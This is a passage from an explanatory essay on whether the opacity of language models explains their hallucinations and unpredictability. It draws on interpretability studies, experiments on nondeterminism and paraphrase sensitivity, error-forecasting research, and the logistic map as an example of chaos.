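Tracing the Karpathy answer came close to cleanly testing whether making a model readable changes its answers, which is the third causal test. Lindsey and colleagues worked out why Haiku had failed to decline, but this did not change its weights, so the same prompt and decoding rule would have produced the same wrong title. The response changed only when they weakened the features responsible. This is strong evidence against the literal version of the opacity argument, that a network makes errors because people can't understand it.

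The evidence supports the repair reading better, because the researchers could not have identified those features without looking inside the model. Mila makes larger claims for this approach in its summary of *From Noise to Narrative*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper. Its researchers gave models increasingly meaningless input and found that more of the models' internal concepts became active, mainly in the middle layers. They compare this to a person seeing familiar shapes in clouds. Suppressing some of these concepts reduced hallucinated content. Mila describes the method as ready for deployment, but its summary does not say how large the reduction was or name a product that uses the method.

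There is little public evidence that such findings have made deployed models hallucinate less. A good test would compare a released model's error rates before and after a change based on what researchers had found inside it. The experiments on Haiku, Gemma, Llama and Qwen did not include that comparison. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 paper cited by Aghzal and colleagues, argues that few findings of this kind have led to concrete improvements in performance. Companies may have used some of them without publishing the results.

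Developers could also fix some of these faults with ordinary code. A few lines could compare each of the web agent's actions with the list and reject any not on it. This would catch every invented element without affecting any valid action, although the model would still have to choose again. The code that keeps Stockfish's chess moves legal works in much the same way. Obscure facts usually have no complete list to check against, so a reliable internal signal would be more valuable for them.

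In the two best-understood cases, developers trained the model to hallucinate less before researchers identified the mechanism involved. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 says that adding training data that encouraged refusals improved the model's factuality scores. Ferrando and colleagues later found the "unknown" feature in the base model and showed, by steering the assistant model, that it affects those refusals. Anthropic had likewise trained Haiku not to guess before anyone traced the "can't answer" circuit.

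The trace of the Karpathy answer suggests a more specific remedy, which is to train models to decline questions that pair a familiar name with a fact they don't know. An experiment by Cheang and colleagues suggests this may be hard. They trained two versions of a model to decline when they would otherwise hallucinate, while still giving correct answers when they could. One was trained on unassociated hallucinations and the other on associated ones. The first learned to decline in 82 per cent of cases and the second in only 33 per cent, apparently because the activations behind associated hallucinations were too similar to those behind correct answers.

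## Whether opacity makes behaviour unpredictable

Even if opacity doesn't cause false answers, it might make them impossible to predict. People who call language models black boxes often add that the models are unpredictable, which can mean at least three things. A model may give different answers to the same request. It may change its answer when someone rewords the question. Or nobody may be able to predict which questions it will get wrong.

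### Identical requests

Random sampling is the most familiar reason a model's answers vary, but they can also vary at temperature 0, when the software doesn't sample. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, which gave the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

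The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the response then continues from different text.

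A model's answer to a prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. A different batch size can therefore change the order of the additions, which can change the result. Engineers often attribute the variation to the order in which parallel processors happen to finish their work, but Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

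The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding can also affect whether an answer is right. Both statements about Feynman's birthplace were true, because Queens is part of New York City. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or type of chips can change a reasoning model's chain of thought and therefore its accuracy.

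None of this depends on whether people can read the network. The fix didn't change the weights or make the model any less opaque. Anyone can read the bigram model's table of birthplaces, yet sampling from it produces "Ana born Lima" on one run and "Ana born Oslo" on the next.

### Reworded questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how much the wording of a question affects language models' answers. They took questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and had a language model paraphrase them. Automatic checks discarded any paraphrase that seemed to change the meaning. People judged about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent had exactly the same meaning. The researchers then gave all the versions to 13 models, none newer than 2025, with random sampling turned off.

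Rewording the questions hardly changed the average scores. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent of the questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4 per cent on average across the different wordings. Results on individual questions varied much more, but gains on some cancelled out losses on others. The researchers marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For 14 per cent of the questions, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all the wordings, and for 30 per cent it got at least two different results.

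Some of this instability affects whether a model guesses, not whether it finds the right answer. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got only about 1 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right, but its results varied with the wording for 47 per cent of the questions. Most of those changes must have been between a false answer and an abstention.

Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question themselves before answering it. They report this as an improvement, because six of the seven models they tested gave more correct answers. But the models tended to guess more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent.

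More drastic rewording has larger effects. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on about 20 versions of each problem. One problem was to find the total thickness of four books. Microsoft's Phi-4 got it right in the original wording, in a very polite version and in one about an artist's studio. When the researchers turned the problem into a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. On a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent in their original wording, but only 38.2 per cent in every version.

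That drop looks worse than it is, because a model that solved each version 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve all 20 versions of a problem only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Thakur and colleagues also used a language model to check that each version still had the same answer, and did not compare its judgements with people's. Still, someone who has seen a model solve a problem once can't assume that it will solve the same problem worded differently.

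Opacity doesn't explain this sensitivity well. When Faghih and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones, even though a network with 32 billion parameters is surely harder to read than one with 0.6 billion. Readable models can also be sensitive to wording, as the trigram model of birthplaces was.

The sensitivity is also partly predictable. Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same kinds of rewording caused the biggest drops in correct answers across models. A developer could therefore use results from one model to guess which rewordings will reduce another's accuracy, without examining the internals of either.

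### Forecasting which answers will be wrong

People can predict events they cannot explain. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. Similarly, someone might forecast a language model's errors from its past record without knowing how the network produces them.

How hard a question seems to people is a simple but unreliable guide to whether a model will fail on it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. They used addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule, and estimated how hard people would expect each item to be. The models got more answers wrong as expected difficulty rose, but they also failed on some very easy items, and there was hardly any level of difficulty at which a user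 could rely on them. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

Participants who judged the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many anagrams, where checking is simple. The models did not generally abstain more often as the questions got harder, so users had little warning of errors.

These results are now dated, because the study included no models that reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples can't show how common such failures are. Scores on easy tests suggest that they became rarer but did not disappear. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly answered 98.9 per cent of a set of simple questions about dates.

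That figure comes from a study that forecast errors much more precisely. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. The scales covered features such as how much logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science a question requires, and how unusual it is. A further scale measured how hard the answer would be to guess.

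For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. The random forests did not use the language models' weights or activations, unlike the probes that predict errors from a model's internal state.

They scored the forecasts by AUROC, which here is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A forecast that uses only the model's average accuracy scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues list the results for each model:

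| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC on familiar tasks | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average, weighted by accuracy | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

So even on unfamiliar benchmarks, the program ranked such a pair of questions correctly about three times in four. Its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. The forecasts are therefore useful for estimating how often a model will fail, but a score of 0.75 is too low for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The forecasts also cover every kind of wrong answer, including mistakes in reasoning, so they do not directly measure how predictable hallucinations are.

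The errors of Babbage-002, which has 1.3 billion parameters, were harder to forecast than those of GPT-4o, which is presumably far larger. This gives no support to the idea that opacity makes errors unpredictable, since one would then expect the largest networks to be the hardest to forecast. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tests contained few questions easy enough for Babbage-002.

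Readability did seem to matter in the forecasting program itself. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model to predict success directly from the text of a question. It predicted as well as the ratings did on familiar tasks, but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks. A program that used averaged numerical representations of the words fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Both probably learned features specific to particular benchmarks, whereas a rating for logical reasoning means the same thing in any test.

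The ratings also provide a limited kind of explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek solved 90.5 per cent of problems on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3 per cent on another. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the second benchmark's greater reasoning demands, which approach or exceed the model's estimated ability. This may be true, and it helps to predict how the model will perform on other problems, but it doesn't describe how the model arrives at a wrong answer.

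### A readable system that is hard to predict

Just as people can predict some systems that they can't read, they can fail to predict a system that they can read completely. The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ·(1 − xₙ)

The biologist Robert May popularised it in 1976, partly as a model of how an animal population changes from year to year. Here x is the population as a share of its largest possible size, and r controls how fast the population grows.

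With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.9216 and 0.289. If someone mismeasures the starting value as 0.200001, the two sequences still differ by less than 0.001 after 10 steps. After 20 steps, one has reached 0.820 and the other 0.031. The error roughly doubles at each step, so measuring ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only three or four steps. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaotic.

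The rule is fully visible, and anyone with a calculator can follow it. Its form alone doesn't make the long-term forecast difficult. With r = 2, the forecast is easy because any starting value between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5. This version is predictable and the other is not, even though both are equally easy to read.

Someone who knows the starting value exactly can find the twentieth value by working through all 20 steps, just as a user can find out what a language model will answer by running it. But people who worry about unpredictable models want a warning before they rely on the answer. For that they need a shortcut, which reading the rule of a chaotic system does not provide.

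A chaotic system can still have predictable long-run averages. In the logistic map with r = 4, the value is above 0.5 about half of the time for almost every starting point, even though a rough measurement of the starting point is not enough to predict the value after 50 steps. For the same reason, a language model's error rate is often easier to forecast than its individual errors.

### What a mechanism would add

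A forecast based on past results relies on new questions resembling old ones in relevant ways. Forecasts get worse as the resemblance weakens, as in the drop from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in their data, which include few examples of some combinations of demands and few very hard questions. More data may help, but developers can't collect data on every condition in which people will use a model.

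The flip-flop experiments are a stronger example, because a forecast based on the transformers' results on ordinary sequences would have missed their errors on unusual ones. Someone who understood that attention takes a weighted average could have predicted errors when hundreds of symbols separate a "read" from the last "write". Similarly, the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy suggests a specific risk when a familiar name is combined with an unfamiliar fact, which a general difficulty rating could miss.

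Testing also can't rule out rare failures. If a model gives a false answer once in 1,000 questions, the chance that it makes no errors in a test of 3,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is much below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would give 1,000 false answers daily, assuming the test questions are typical of what users ask.

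Knowing how a system works can let us guarantee limits on its behaviour even when we can't predict exactly what it will do. The logistic map with r = 4 is chaotic, but it can never produce a number above 1, because x(1 − x) is never greater than 1/4. A programmer can check that Stockfish's code allows only legal moves even if they can't predict its next move. Amodei similarly hopes that interpretability will help developers set bounds on a model's errors. Nobody has yet derived such a bound on false statements from the weights of a large language model.
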